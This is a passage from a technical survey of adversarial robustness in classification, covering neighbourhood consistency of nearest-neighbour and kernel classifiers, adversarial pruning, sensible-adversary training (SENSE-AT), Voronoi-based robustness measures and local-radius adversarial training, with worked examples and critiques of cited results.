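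Theorem 5, that no equally accurate classifier can have a strictly larger region around every input, is wrong as worded. A counterexample has four inputs, $(0,0)$ and $(0,10)$ with label 1 and $(1,0)$ and $(1,10)$ with label 0. The region of $(0,0)$ is the part of the half-plane left of 1/2 that is closer to $(0,0)$ than to $(1,10)$, so it ends at a height of about 5. But $h^*$ gives label 1 to the entire half-plane. The same holds at the other three inputs, so all four regions can grow without losing accuracy. The proof assumes that a region can grow only by overlapping a region of the other class, but here each region can grow into space that $h^*$ already labels the same way.

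A weaker claim still holds. The regions of one class together cover every point that is closer to that class than to the rest of the support. If $\mu(x)$ varies continuously over the support, as the proofs assume, an accurate classifier that is robust on all the regions must therefore agree with $h^*$ everywhere except at ties.

Such a shift may still be worthwhile, which is why Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri call $h^*$ only a local maximum. Suppose that 99% of examples are at 0 with label 0 and 1% are at 1 with label 1. Moving the boundary from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the average distance between an input and the boundary from 0.5 to 0.89. The rare class loses most of its protection, and the theorem does not include a comparison of that loss with the common class's gain.

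### Neighbourhood consistency

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri avoid the defect of Chowdhury and Urner's exact loss, which no learner can meet on some distributions, by shrinking the regions by a factor $\kappa$ between 0 and 1:

$$V_x^{\kappa}=\{z : \|z-x\|<\kappa\,\mathrm{dist}(z,O(x))\}.$$

The largest ball around $x$ inside this region has a radius of $\kappa/(1+\kappa)$ times the distance to the other class, or a third of that distance at $\kappa=1/2$.

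A learner is neighbourhood consistent if, for every distribution and all $\epsilon,\delta,\kappa$ between 0 and 1, there is a sample size beyond which

$$\Pr_{S\sim P^n}\big[A_{\mathcal V^{\kappa}}(A(S))\ge 1-\mathcal L^B-\epsilon\big]\ge 1-\delta.$$

The same learner must eventually succeed for every value of $\kappa$ below 1, so the user never chooses one. The learner may need far more data as $\kappa$ approaches 1.

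### Why does a region need more votes than a point?

The $k$-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each point the majority label of its $k$ closest training examples. It is consistent for the 0/1 loss if $k$ grows without limit while $k/n$ goes to zero. The growth can be arbitrarily slow, because misclassifying a small share of points lowers accuracy only slightly. But a single misclassified point in the region of $x$ is enough to make the classifier not robust at $x$.

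Suppose that 10,000 examples lie along a line, the correct label is 0 throughout, and noise flips 10% of the labels. The five nearest neighbours of any point are consecutive examples, so there are 9,996 possible voting groups. Each group has a 0.86% chance of a wrong majority. This barely affects accuracy, but the expected number of wrong groups is about 86, scattered along the line. With 25 neighbours, the probability falls to about 1.6 in ten million, and the expected number of wrong groups to less than 0.002.

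In general, the probability of a wrong majority falls like $e^{-ck}$, where $c$ depends on how lopsided the labels are, while the number of possible groups grows like a power of $n$. Making every group correct therefore takes a $k$ of at least some multiple of $\log n$. Where the two labels are almost equally likely, $c$ is close to zero, so no fixed multiple is enough everywhere. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that $k$-nearest-neighbours is neighbourhood consistent if

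$$\frac{k}{n}\to 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{k}{\log n}\to\infty.$$

They also prove that the second condition is necessary. In their counterexample, inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$ and the probability of label 1 at $x$ is $x$, so the correct label switches at 1/2. If $k$ is at most a constant times $\log n$, wrong majorities keep appearing at some fixed distance from 1/2, however large the sample. Each one spoils many inputs. At $\kappa=1/2$, for example, a single point at 0.4 with the wrong label lies in the regions of all inputs between 0.35 and 0.45.

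With $k=10\ln n$ neighbours (138 for a million examples), the probability of a wrong majority at distance $t$ from 1/2 is about $(1-4t^2)^{k/2}=n^{5\ln(1-4t^2)}$. When this exponent is above $-1$, which holds for $t$ up to 0.21, the roughly $n$ groups of neighbours almost surely include some with a wrong majority. At $\kappa=1/2$, these errors make the classifier non-robust at every input within 0.32 of the midpoint. In the limit, the classifier reaches the best possible accuracy of 75%, but its astuteness is only 33%.

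*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) showed that with a constant $k$, the classifier has no robustness in the limit wherever labels are noisy, while a fast-growing $k$ makes it as robust as the Bayes classifier. The growth required was too fast for practical use, and the paper did not settle whether it was necessary. By the result above, it is enough for neighbourhood consistency that $k$ grows faster than $\log n$.

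Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri derive the positive result from a general theorem about weighted votes. Its conditions apply to every point of the space, including points far from any data. Besides ordinary consistency, the theorem requires voters to be close, in a sense that depends on the data. Let $r_p(z)$ be the radius of the smallest ball around $z$ that contains a share $p$ of the distribution. For every $p$, the total weight of examples farther from $z$ than $r_p(z)$ must go to zero. This radius is large in a wide gap, so distant examples may vote there as long as no others are much closer, and one rule can work in regions of very different scale. The other conditions limit the weight of any single example relative to $\log T$, where $T$ is the number of distinct groups of voters that the method can form. For nearest neighbours, each weight is $1/k$ and $T$ is at most a power of $n$, which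 recovers the condition $\log n/k\to0$.

### Kernels and histograms

A kernel classifier lets every training example vote, with a weight proportional to $K(\|z-x_i\|/h_n)$. The function $K$ decreases with distance, and the bandwidth $h_n$ sets the scale on which it does so. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove neighbourhood consistency under four conditions:

- $K$ is decreasing and has a finite integral over the input space.
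- The bandwidth shrinks, but not too fast for accuracy: $h_n\to0$ and $nh_n^d\to\infty$.
- $K$ falls faster than any power of distance: $K(cu)/K(u)\to0$ as $u\to\infty$, for every $c>1$.
- The bandwidth also shrinks slowly enough that distant examples keep some weight: $\frac{n}{\log n}K(u/h_n)\to\infty$ for every $u\ge0$.

The third condition ensures that, far from the data, closer examples outweigh more numerous ones. Suppose that 10% of examples are at −1 with label 0 and 90% are at 1 with label 1. The correct boundary is at 0. With the polynomial kernel $K(u)=1/(1+u^2)$ and a small bandwidth, weights fall with the square of distance, so nine times as many examples make up for three times the distance. The boundary settles at −0.5, and the classifier is robust at −1 only for $\kappa$ up to 1/3, even though it labels both points correctly. With an exponential kernel, $K(u)=e^{-u}$, the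 boundary moves to 0 as the bandwidth shrinks.

The fourth condition plays the same role as $k/\log n\to\infty$. For the exponential kernel, it requires the bandwidth to shrink more slowly than $1/\log n$. If only accuracy is required, the bandwidth in the plane can shrink much faster, for example at the rate $n^{-1/3}$.

Histogram classifiers divide the space into boxes, keep splitting any box that contains more than a certain number of examples, and label each box by majority vote. Empty boxes get a default label. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) gives an example in which label 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1/4 and label 0 evenly between 1/2 and 1. The box from 1/4 to 1/2 never contains an example, so it always gets the default label, 0. At a fixed radius of 0.1, all label 1 inputs above 0.15 fail. If the two labels are equally common, astuteness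 is 0.8, and more data cannot raise it. Shrunken regions do not help much either, because a share $\kappa$ of the label 1 inputs still fails. A nearest-neighbour classifier avoids this problem because every point in the gap has a nearest example.

### A test on two circles

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested the kernel conditions on data in the plane. Inputs with label 1 lie on a circle of radius 1 and make up 70% of the data. Inputs with label 0 lie on a circle of radius 0.2 inside it. The small circle is off centre, so the gap is 0.3 on one side and 1.3 on the other. Noise flips 20% of the labels, which limits accuracy and astuteness to 0.8.

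They compared an exponential kernel that meets all the conditions with the polynomial kernel above. Because they had designed the distribution, they could compute the regions $V_x^\kappa$, which is impossible for real data. They checked each region on a grid with a spacing of 0.01 and covered the space between grid points with a bound on how fast the classifier's vote can change. With the exponential kernel, astuteness rose toward 0.8 for $\kappa$ of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, though more slowly for the larger values. With the polynomial kernel, accuracy was good, but astuteness did not converge and was worse for larger $\kappa$.

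Each result averages three trials of 20 test points. With 60 points in all, an astuteness of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the plots can show a trend but not small differences.

The comparison also changes the bandwidth along with the kernel. The bandwidth is $1/(10\sqrt{\log n})$ for the exponential kernel and $1/(10n^{1/3})$ for the polynomial one. With 1,000 examples, these are about 0.038 and 0.010, while neighbouring examples on the large circle are 0.009 apart on average. Near that circle, the polynomial kernel therefore relies on a few votes, a fifth of which are wrong.

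Its slow decay probably does not explain the failure. Let $p$ and $q$ be the distances from a point between the circles to the centres of the large and the small one. With unlimited data and a vanishing bandwidth, the polynomial kernel's votes are tied where

$$\frac{0.7}{1-p^2}=\frac{0.3}{q^2-0.04}.$$

This boundary differs from that of $h^*$, but it enters the regions $V_x^\kappa$ only when $\kappa$ is above about 0.58. Astuteness should therefore recover at the three tested values of $\kappa$ once the sample is large enough.

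The conditions also don't explain why the exponential kernel did so well. The fourth condition requires a quantity to grow without limit, but at a distance of 1 that quantity is about $5\times10^{-12}$ for a million examples and exceeds 1 only for samples larger than $10^{47}$. The conditions are sufficient for robustness in the limit, but a classifier can evidently be robust with far fewer examples.

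### Pruning for a fixed radius

The earlier theory uses the same robustness radius $r$ everywhere. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri call a learner $r$-consistent if its astuteness at any radius slightly below $r$ approaches the highest astuteness that any classifier has at $r$. They first consider classes more than $2r$ apart. Nearest neighbours is then $r$-consistent even with $k=1$, because there are no noisy labels that a vote among more neighbours would need to correct. *On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* (2024) justifies assuming separated classes by arguing that researchers choose test radii small enough for the label to stay the same throughout the ball.

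| Learner | Accuracy | Fixed radius, classes more than $2r$ apart | Neighbourhood consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k$-nearest-neighbours | $k\to\infty$, $k/n\to0$ | $k/n\to0$ | $k/\log n\to\infty$, $k/n\to0$ |
| Kernel | $h_n\to0$, $nh_n^d\to\infty$ | $h_n\to0$, fast decay of $K$ | all four conditions |
| Histogram | succeeds | can fail | can fail |

For classes that are closer together or overlap, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, proposed adversarial pruning. It removes as few training examples as possible so that no two with different labels are within $2r$ of each other, then trains any non-parametric method on the rest. The removed examples are the smallest set that includes at least one from every conflicting pair. With two classes, fast matching algorithms can find this set. It is the same size as the largest collection of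 conflicting pairs that share no example, so pruning is the finite-sample counterpart of the pairing argument that bounds the robust loss from below. With three or more classes, finding the smallest set is NP-hard, but a greedy method removes at most twice as many examples as necessary.

Pruning also handles label noise. If 10% of the labels in a dense cluster are wrong, it mostly removes the wrongly labelled examples because they are fewer, and one neighbour is then enough. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that pruning followed by $k$-nearest-neighbours is $r$-consistent for every distribution if $k/n\to0$, and that the same holds for kernel classifiers whose kernels decay fast enough. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* had rejected this form of pruning because the largest separated subset can be unstable even in large samples, and proposed keeping every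 example whose label and surroundings are clear instead. The later guarantee is compatible with this instability because quite different subsets can produce equally astute classifiers.

Pruning converges to the robust-Bayes classifier and shares its faults. In a large sample from the three clusters, pruning at a radius of 2 removes every example at A, because A has fewer examples than B. Nearest neighbours trained on the remaining examples then mislabels A entirely. The same happens at a radius of 0.8, even though an error-free classifier would have done equally well on the robust loss. Without pruning, nearest neighbours labels all three clusters correctly and puts its boundaries halfway between them, so it meets the adaptive standard.

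Within their limited scope, the experiments with pruning broadly support the theory. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri used two interlocking half-moons in the plane. Without noise, the astuteness of 1-nearest-neighbour at radius 0.1 approached 1 as the sample grew, while that of a histogram approached 0.5. With noisy positions and pruning, astuteness at radius 0.09 was 0.8 for 1-nearest-neighbour and 0.7 for the histogram. These tests computed the nearest misclassified point exactly, so a failed attack could not be mistaken for robustness.

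Yang and colleagues tested pruning with a radius of 0.3 on nine data sets whose features were scaled between 0 and 1. They compared the average distance to the nearest adversarial example before and after. For 1-nearest-neighbour, pruning increased this distance by a factor of 1.2 to 4.7, while adversarial training reduced it on eight of the nine data sets. But the average includes only correctly classified inputs, so it does not reflect the errors that pruning adds, and a classifier that gave nearly every input the same label would score very well.

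Pruning also has a practical advantage. Yang and colleagues find the nearest adversarial example by dividing the space into pieces on which the classifier's label is constant and searching each piece. For 1-nearest-neighbour there are only $n$ pieces, but for larger $k$ the number can grow like $n^k$, so exact search quickly becomes infeasible. Neighbourhood consistency needs many votes, so the robustness it provides is much harder to verify.

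### Rates and neural networks

Neighbourhood consistency guarantees success as the sample size goes to infinity, but it doesn't specify how large a sample is enough. No sample-size formula could work for all distributions, because a neighbourhood consistent learner is also consistent for the 0/1 loss, and no convergence rate for accuracy holds for every distribution. A useful rate would need assumptions about how smoothly $\mu(x)$ changes, how quickly it moves away from 1/2 and how thinly the data cover the support.

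Later work has studied convergence rates, mainly for attacks in the standard setting. *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* (2024) notes that the earlier consistency results for nearest neighbours and kernels do not establish the best possible rate. Many other analyses only bound the loss from above, so they cannot rule out a faster learner. That paper and *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) both study regression, where the output is a number instead of a label. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) extends the study of optimal rates to classification and relates them to the geometry of the decision boundary.

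None of the consistency theorems above covers neural networks, because the theorems require weights that depend on the positions of the training examples but not on their labels. This also excludes decision trees that use labels to choose their splits. The difference between networks and the classifiers the theorems cover matters most outside the support of the data distribution. A nearest-neighbour classifier extends the labels on each side of a gap into the gap because it classifies by distance, whereas the boundaries of Chowdhury's small networks often ran right beside the data. Yang and colleagues raised but did not answer the question of whether robustly trained networks approach the robust-Bayes classifier.

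## Can perturbations that change the true label be left out of the loss?

The adaptive losses described so far change the size or shape of the whole region around an input. Another approach keeps one radius for all inputs and removes from each ball only the points whose true label differs from the input's. A perturbation that moves the input to such a point is called class-changing, and a classifier is right to change its label there. This approach is difficult because it requires knowing the true label throughout the ball, including at points that never occur as data.

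### Adversarial risk relative to a base classifier

In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) define the true label by means of a base classifier $g$, a rule that gives every possible input a label. For images, they have human vision in mind. Their adversarial risk of a classifier $h$ is

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(h)=\Pr\big[h(x)=g(x),\ \text{and } h(z)\neq g(x)\text{ for some } z\in B_r(x)\text{ with } g(z)=g(x)\big].$$

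Suggala and colleagues treat inputs on which $h$ disagrees with $g$ before any attack as ordinary errors, so these inputs do not count towards $R_{\mathrm{adv}}(h)$. Training minimises $\mathcal{L}^{0/1}(h)+\lambda R_{\mathrm{adv}}(h)$, where $\lambda\ge0$ is the weight on robustness.

If the base classifier $g$ is a Bayes classifier, every minimiser is also a Bayes classifier, whatever the value of $\lambda$. This is because $g$ has an adversarial risk of zero, so its total is $\mathcal{L}^{B}$. No classifier can have a lower total, and any classifier with a 0/1 loss above $\mathcal{L}^{B}$ has a higher one. Suggala and colleagues prove the same result for the logistic loss, a smooth substitute for the 0/1 loss, if $|\mu(x)-1/2|$ exceeds some positive constant for almost all inputs. Both results assume that the learner can choose any classifier.

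For the usual robust loss, which has no condition on $g(z)$, Suggala and colleagues prove that the minimisers are Bayes classifiers if some Bayes classifier has a margin area of probability zero, the same condition as in Chowdhury and Urner's later theorem. Without such a classifier, a large enough $\lambda$ makes the minimisers inaccurate. This is because a constant classifier has no adversarial risk, since no attack can change its output, and at a large $\lambda$ its ordinary errors add less to the loss than the vulnerability of an accurate classifier does.

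An experiment tested the borderline case on two squares 2 apart, with 30% label noise. Linear classifiers trained on 100,000 examples kept the lowest possible error rate, 30%, at every $\ell_\infty$ radius up to 1. At larger radii, the error rate could rise if $\lambda$ was large.

The usefulness of the new definition depends on the quality of its base classifier $g$. Suggala and colleagues say that if $g$ is not a Bayes classifier, a small $\lambda$ favours accuracy and a large one favours agreement with $g$, but a large $\lambda$ can instead favour a classifier that disagrees with $g$ on most of the data. In the three-cluster example at radius 2, suppose that $g$ wrongly gives label 1 to everything below 1.2, including cluster B, and is right elsewhere. B is then an allowed perturbation of A, so every accurate classifier fails at A and has a total of at least $0.2\lambda$. Copying $g$ gives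 a total of 0.4, because B makes up 40% of the data. A classifier that gives label 0 to everything below 5 mislabels A, but its adversarial risk is zero and its total is 0.2. For any $\lambda$ above 1, this total is lower than the other two, although the classifier disagrees with $g$ on 60% of the data. This is possible because a classifier also avoids adversarial risk at a point if it already disagrees with $g$ there before any perturbation.

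### Why might accurate classifiers still need adversarial training?

When only Bayes classifiers minimise the combined objective, Suggala and colleagues say that ordinary training is enough, provided that all Bayes classifiers agree except on a set of probability zero. Strictly, this condition is too weak, because the Bayes classifiers would have to agree at every point an attacker can reach. For example, if inputs are spread evenly over a line segment, changing a classifier's label at a single point does not reduce its accuracy but makes every input within distance $r$ of that point vulnerable.

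Even when the optimum is robust, a classifier close to it may not be. Suggala and colleagues show this with two classes that follow bell-shaped distributions around opposite centres. Only a few input coordinates carry information about the label, and the Bayes classifier is linear and ignores the rest. They compare it with a classifier that gives each irrelevant coordinate a tiny weight.

For example, suppose the centres lie at distance 3 from the origin, the noise has standard deviation 1 in every coordinate, and the rival gives weights of $\pm0.01$ to 10,000 irrelevant coordinates. The Bayes classifier misclassifies 0.13% of inputs and the rival 0.22%. An attacker who shifts each irrelevant coordinate by 0.18 in the harmful direction moves the rival's score by 18. A typical input's score is 9 from the boundary, so the attack succeeds on more than 99% of inputs. None of these shifts changes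 the true label, because the Bayes classifier ignores the irrelevant coordinates.

A restricted family of classifiers can cause the same problem. In another of their theorems, the learner can use only half of the informative coordinates, which raises the error rate by less than 10 percentage points but leaves the classifier open to tiny attacks on nearly all inputs. The theorem gives an adversarial risk above 0.95. But their definition excludes inputs on which the classifier disagrees with the base classifier before any attack. These make up about 13% of inputs, so the risk cannot exceed about 0.87. The figure of 0.95 makes sense only if it includes them.

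The case for adversarial training is clearest when the data lie on a thin surface. Suppose that the irrelevant coordinates are always zero. Their weights then have no effect on accuracy, so there are many Bayes classifiers. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the value of its coordinate, so these weights keep their random starting values. Suggala and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier is as accurate as possible but has an adversarial risk of at least 0.95. More data from the same distribution cannot help, but adversarial training moves inputs off the surface, so that reducing these weights lowers the loss.

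Suggala and colleagues do not propose an algorithm for minimising their new risk. They suggest querying the base classifier directly, or replacing it with a "teacher" network trained on plenty of labelled data from a related task.

### The sensible adversary

Kim and Wang use a Bayes classifier $h^B$ as the base. Their sensible adversary leaves an example alone if $h^B$ mislabels it. Otherwise it looks for the most harmful point in the set

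$$S_r(x,y)=\{z:\|z-x\|\le r,\ h^B(z)=y\},$$

which is the ball without the part where the Bayes label differs from $y$. The sensible loss of a classifier is its loss at the point the adversary chooses. With deterministic labels and $\lambda=1$, the expected sensible loss is identical to Suggala and colleagues' objective with $g=h^B$. Under label noise, the two differ in how they count attacks on examples whose label is not the more likely one.

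Kim and Wang prove that the Bayes classifier $h^B$ minimises the expected sensible loss. The adversary can move an example only to points where $h^B$ gives the right label, so it can never make $h^B$ err, and the sensible loss of $h^B$ equals its 0/1 loss. They also prove that no classifier has a lower robust loss at radius $r$ than $h^B$ on inputs outside the margin area around the boundary of $h^B$. Inside the margin area, another classifier may do better, as in the touching-classes example.

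They also argue that sensible robustness can improve accuracy. In their example, the true distribution fills a unit square, but the learner sees data only from nine small squares inside it, each 1/6 wide. A classifier can be perfect on the nine squares and wrong everywhere else, which gives an error rate of 75% on the full square. A classifier with zero sensible loss must also be right within distance $r$ of the nine squares, so its worst-case error rate is 45% at $r=0.04$ and zero at $r=1/12$, where the enlarged squares cover the full square.

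The improvement comes from information the learner does not have. The sensible adversary needs the correct label at every point between the nine squares, and anyone who knew those labels could add the points to the training data.

### SENSE-AT, step by step

A training algorithm has no access to $h^B$, so Kim and Wang replace it with the network under training. With the 0/1 loss this would achieve nothing. The adversary could move an example only to points that the network already labels correctly, so no attack could ever succeed, and the sensible loss would equal the 0/1 loss for every network. Their algorithm, SENSE-AT, therefore uses cross-entropy and a confidence threshold $c$, for which they recommend values between 0.5 and 1. Let $\hat p(z)$ be the probability that the network gives to the true label $y$ at the point $z$. For each training image $x$, the algorithm works as follows:

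1. If $\hat p(x)$ is below $c$, it leaves the image unaltered.
2. Otherwise it takes a step of projected gradient descent within the ball of radius $r$.
3. If $\hat p$ has fallen below $c$, it returns to the previous position and stops. If not, it takes another step, up to a fixed number.
4. It updates the network with the cross-entropy loss at the final position and the original label.

If $\tilde x$ is the position that an attack on the whole ball would reach, the resulting loss is approximately

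$$\max\Big(0,\,-\log\hat p(x)-\log\tfrac1c\Big)+\min\Big(-\log\hat p(\tilde x),\,\log\tfrac1c\Big).$$

The second term limits how far an attack can raise the loss. With $c=0.5$, the limit is $\log2\approx0.69$. If an attack lowers the probability of an image's true label from 0.9 to 0.2, ordinary adversarial training gives a loss of 1.61, and SENSE-AT gives 0.69. If the attack lowers the probability only from 0.95 to 0.8, both give 0.22. If the probability is 0.4 before any attack, SENSE-AT gives a loss of 0.92, the same as training without attacks. At $c=1$ SENSE-AT becomes ordinary training, and as $c$ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training on the full ball.

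In the first of these cases the loss is constant, so its gradient is zero and the network could learn nothing from the image. The algorithm avoids this by treating the altered image as a fixed input and raising the network's confidence there, which lets the next attack move the image slightly further. Kim and Wang call this implicit loss truncation. The resulting updates do not follow the gradient of the truncated loss, and the theorem about the Bayes classifier does not cover them.

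The step size matters too. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, each step was 2/255 and the radius was 8/255. If the first step lowers the confidence below $c$, the algorithm returns to the original image, so the model isn't trained to be robust around that image.

### What did SENSE-AT achieve?

On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, Kim and Wang report 99.51% accuracy on unaltered images and 91.74% under an attack of 500 steps with 20 random restarts. They also trained a series of small networks. With adversarial training on the full ball, the three smallest produced a constant output. With SENSE-AT, only the smallest did, and only with $c=0$.

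Their CIFAR-10 comparison used a large residual network, $c=0.5$ and a radius of 8/255. It included Zhang and colleagues' TRADES, which penalizes changes in output within the ball; MART, a variant of TRADES that treats misclassified images separately; MMA, which tries to increase each image's distance from the decision boundary; and Balaji and colleagues' training with local radii, which Kim and Wang reran from the published code. The table gives percentage accuracy on unaltered images, under a one-step attack, and under a 100-step attack with five restarts.

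| Training method | Unaltered | One step | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 83.62 | 61.61 | 55.81 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 60.87 | 55.40 |
| MMA | 88.59 | 60.37 | 43.90 |
| Balaji and colleagues | 89.55 | 62.20 | 50.04 |
| SENSE-AT | 90.96 | 65.52 | 49.14 |

SENSE-AT had the highest accuracy on unaltered images. It scored 6.0 points higher than TRADES on those images but 6.3 points lower under the strongest attack, so it shifted the trade-off between accuracy and robustness without removing it.

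The robustness figures are probably a little too high, because raising the number of restarts from 5 to 20 lowered accuracy by about another 2 points on the first 100 test images. Attacks computed on the other four networks were much weaker and left SENSE-AT between 64% and 71% accurate. The DeepFool results are almost uninformative, because the attack barely changed the accuracy of any network, and MMA scored higher under it than on unaltered images. Kim and Wang ran all these tests themselves and did not use RobustBench's four-attack set in this comparison, so the results cannot be compared directly with its leaderboards.

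The claim that the method is insensitive to $c$ holds for the larger MNIST networks but not for small networks on CIFAR-10. In one of the small networks, raising $c$ from 0.1 to 0.7 increased accuracy on unaltered images from 61.5% to 72.1% and cut accuracy under attack from 27.6% to 4.7%.

Kim and Wang say that perturbations of 8/255 cause no noticeable change of class on CIFAR-10. If so, the sensible adversary can reach practically the same points as an ordinary one, so the extra accuracy must come from limiting the loss on difficult images, not from leaving out class-changing perturbations. Their explanation is that the networks are too small to be both accurate and robust, in which case truncation helps by not requiring robustness on every image.

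Their simulation in the plane shows the harm such a choice can do. Half of the data have label 0 and lie around $(-1,0)$. The rest have label 1 and lie around $(1,7)$ and $(1,-7)$, with the upper cluster slightly larger. At a radius of 1.6, almost no perturbation crosses the Bayes boundary, which curves around the label 0 cluster. But the learner can use only a straight boundary. Adversarial training never converged, while SENSE-AT stayed close to the vertical line halfway between the classes.

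That vertical line makes almost no errors, but it is only 1 away from each centre, so it is robust on about 0.1% of the data. A sloping line that misclassifies the lower cluster has an accuracy of 77.5% and keeps nearly all of that accuracy under attack. Kim and Wang present the outcome as a success because accuracy is preserved. The sloping line is far better for a defender who expects regular attacks, and none of the perturbations involved changes the true label.

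### Cells around the training points

*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) uses distance alone, without a base classifier, to decide which points to leave out. The Voronoi cell of a training point normally contains everything closer to it than to any other training point. Here, only training points with a different label limit the cell, so an attack on $x$ may reach any point that is closer to $x$ than to all of those training points. These cells are the finite-sample counterpart of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's neighbourhood preserving regions.

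They object to balls because, when the data lie on a thin surface, balls around the training points cover only a negligible part of the band within distance $r$ of the surface, while the cells cover all of it. Under the $\ell_2$ distance each cell is convex, and solving a quadratic program gives its closest point to a given position. To save time, the training procedure instead takes gradient steps from $x$ and checks after each one whether the altered image is closer to a training point of another class than to $x$.

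Kim, Parviainen and Malde, in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, turn the cells into a measure of robustness. They restore an outer radius and let every other training point limit the cell, whatever its label. For a set $X$ of labelled points, the region that an attack on $x$ may use is

$$R_r(x)=B_r(x)\cap\{z:\|z-x\|<\|z-x'\|\text{ for all other }x'\in X\}.$$

Voronoi-epsilon accuracy is the share of points in $X$ whose whole region the classifier labels correctly. The regions never overlap, so a classifier can label all of them correctly at any radius. If $r$ is less than half the smallest distance between two points in $X$, no ball reaches the edge of its cell, and the measure equals ordinary adversarial accuracy.

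1-nearest-neighbour is the best possible classifier under this measure. Every point in the region of $x$ is closer to $x$ than to any other training point, so this classifier gives it the label of $x$ and scores 100% at every radius. As the radius grows without limit, the regions grow into the full cells. A classifier that still scores 100% must give each cell the label of its training point, so it agrees with 1-nearest-neighbour everywhere except on the borders between cells.

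An earlier form of the measure, genuine adversarial accuracy, checks only points whose distance to the nearest data point is exactly $r$. Suppose that label 0 data fill the interval from −2 to −1 and label 1 data fill the interval from 1 to 2. At a radius of 0.5, the points to check are −2.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 2.5. A classifier that switches from label 0 to label 1 at 1 misclassifies 0.5 and scores 75%. At any radius of at least 1, the gap between the classes contains no points to check, and the score rises to 100%. A good score at a large radius therefore does not guarantee a good one at a smaller radius, so one has to look at the scores at all radii.

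Voronoi-epsilon accuracy never rises with the radius, but it depends heavily on how many points $X$ contains. Suppose 100 training points with label 1 lie evenly between 8.9 and 9.1, and a classifier wrongly gives label 0 to everything below 8.8. At radius 2, the balls around all 100 points contain wrong labels, but only the leftmost point's Voronoi region extends below 8.8. The classifier therefore scores 99% on this cluster, although a perturbation of size 0.3 is enough to make it misclassify any of the points. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's cells avoid this problem because neighbours with the same label do not limit them.

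The optimality theorem concerns training data. Kim and colleagues say that they leave generalisation to new data aside and assume that every input has a unique label, which excludes the label noise that undermines 1-nearest-neighbour. If one computes the measure on a test set, the best classifier is the nearest-neighbour classifier built from that test set, but no learner has access to the test set. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, 1-nearest-neighbour under the $\ell_2$ distance labels only about 35% of held-out images correctly.

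The 1-nearest-neighbour classifier does much better on easier tasks. In *On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier*, Hagai and Weiss compared it with TRADES on 135 two-class problems from CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images), and it had higher average accuracy under attack. It was also more robust than almost all of 69 networks from a public robustness leaderboard when the perturbations differed slightly from those used to train the networks. These results suggest that distance to the training data can protect against attacks that adversarial training did not anticipate, but they do not make the classifier competitive on all ten CIFAR-10 classes.

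### Cutting the ball or shrinking it

The three-cluster example shows how the proposals differ. Cluster A is at 0 with label 1, B is at 1 with label 0, and C is at 9 with label 1. Each cluster contributes one training point, and the outer radius is 2 for every loss that has one. The base classifier is the margin-canonical Bayes classifier, which switches at 0.5 and 5.

| Loss | Checked at A | Checked at B | Checked at C |
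|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ball | −2 to 2 | −1 to 3 | 7 to 11 |
| Ball cut by the base classifier | −2 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 3 | 7 to 11 |
| Voronoi-epsilon | −2 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 3 | 7 to 11 |
| Voronoi constraints | below 0.5 | 0.5 to 5 | above 5 |
| Resized ball, $c=1/2$ | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 5 to 13 |

Only the fixed balls at A and B conflict. The resized ball at A shrinks on both sides because of a neighbour on one side, so it misses wrong labels between −1.5 and −1 that the cut balls detect. At C, the resized ball and the Voronoi constraints both detect the error if a classifier switches at 6 instead of 5, but the balls of radius 2 do not reach that far. Cutting corrects a radius that is too large, while resizing and the unlimited cells also correct one that is too small.

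The losses also differ in what must be known to compute them. Suggala and colleagues' risk and the exact sensible loss require the true label at every point in every ball. The Voronoi losses and the resized balls require only labelled training points and a distance, but they assume that a point has the same true label as its nearest training example. This may be false even if every training label is correct, because the $\ell_2$ distance between two photographs is a poor guide to whether they show the same thing.

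With resized balls, a single wrong label removes more of the protection around a correct example than it does with cells, but the error spreads over less of the space. If a training point is added at 0.1 with label 0 when it should have label 1, resizing shrinks A's region to the interval from −0.05 to 0.05, and the mislabeled point imposes label 0 only from 0.05 to 0.15. With Voronoi-epsilon regions, A's region still extends down to −2, but the mislabeled point imposes label 0 from 0.05 to 0.55. Under Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's constraints, the mislabeled point's region extends to 4.55, although the part beyond 0.5 should have label 0 anyway.

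The exact sensible adversary would leave the false point where it is, because the Bayes classifier assigns it a different label. SENSE-AT does the same as long as the network gives the false label a probability below $c$, so it doesn't spread the error either. But SENSE-AT also relies on the network when the network is wrong. If the network's prediction switches at 8.5 instead of 5, an attack on C stops near 8.5, just as an attack on A rightly stops near 0.5. In both cases, the update then raises the network's confidence in label 1 at the stopping point. At A, training on B counteracts this. C has no nearby examples with label 0, so the boundary can move away from C over many updates, provided that the first step of the attack doesn't already cross the threshold.

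## How do neural network training methods choose a radius for each example?

Like SENSE-AT, the main methods for training image networks with local radii attack the network as it learns and use the outcome to set the radius for later attacks on the same image. They do not measure the distances between training examples, which determine the size of resized balls and Voronoi cells.

### Raising the radius when an attack fails

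Instance adaptive adversarial training, the method of Balaji and colleagues, stores a radius $r_i$ for every training image. Ideally this would be the largest radius at which the ball contains no images of another class. Since nobody knows that distance in advance, the method adjusts the radius once per epoch, which is one pass through the training set:

1. It attacks the image at radius $r_i+\gamma$. If the network still gives the right label, the target radius is $r_i+\gamma$.
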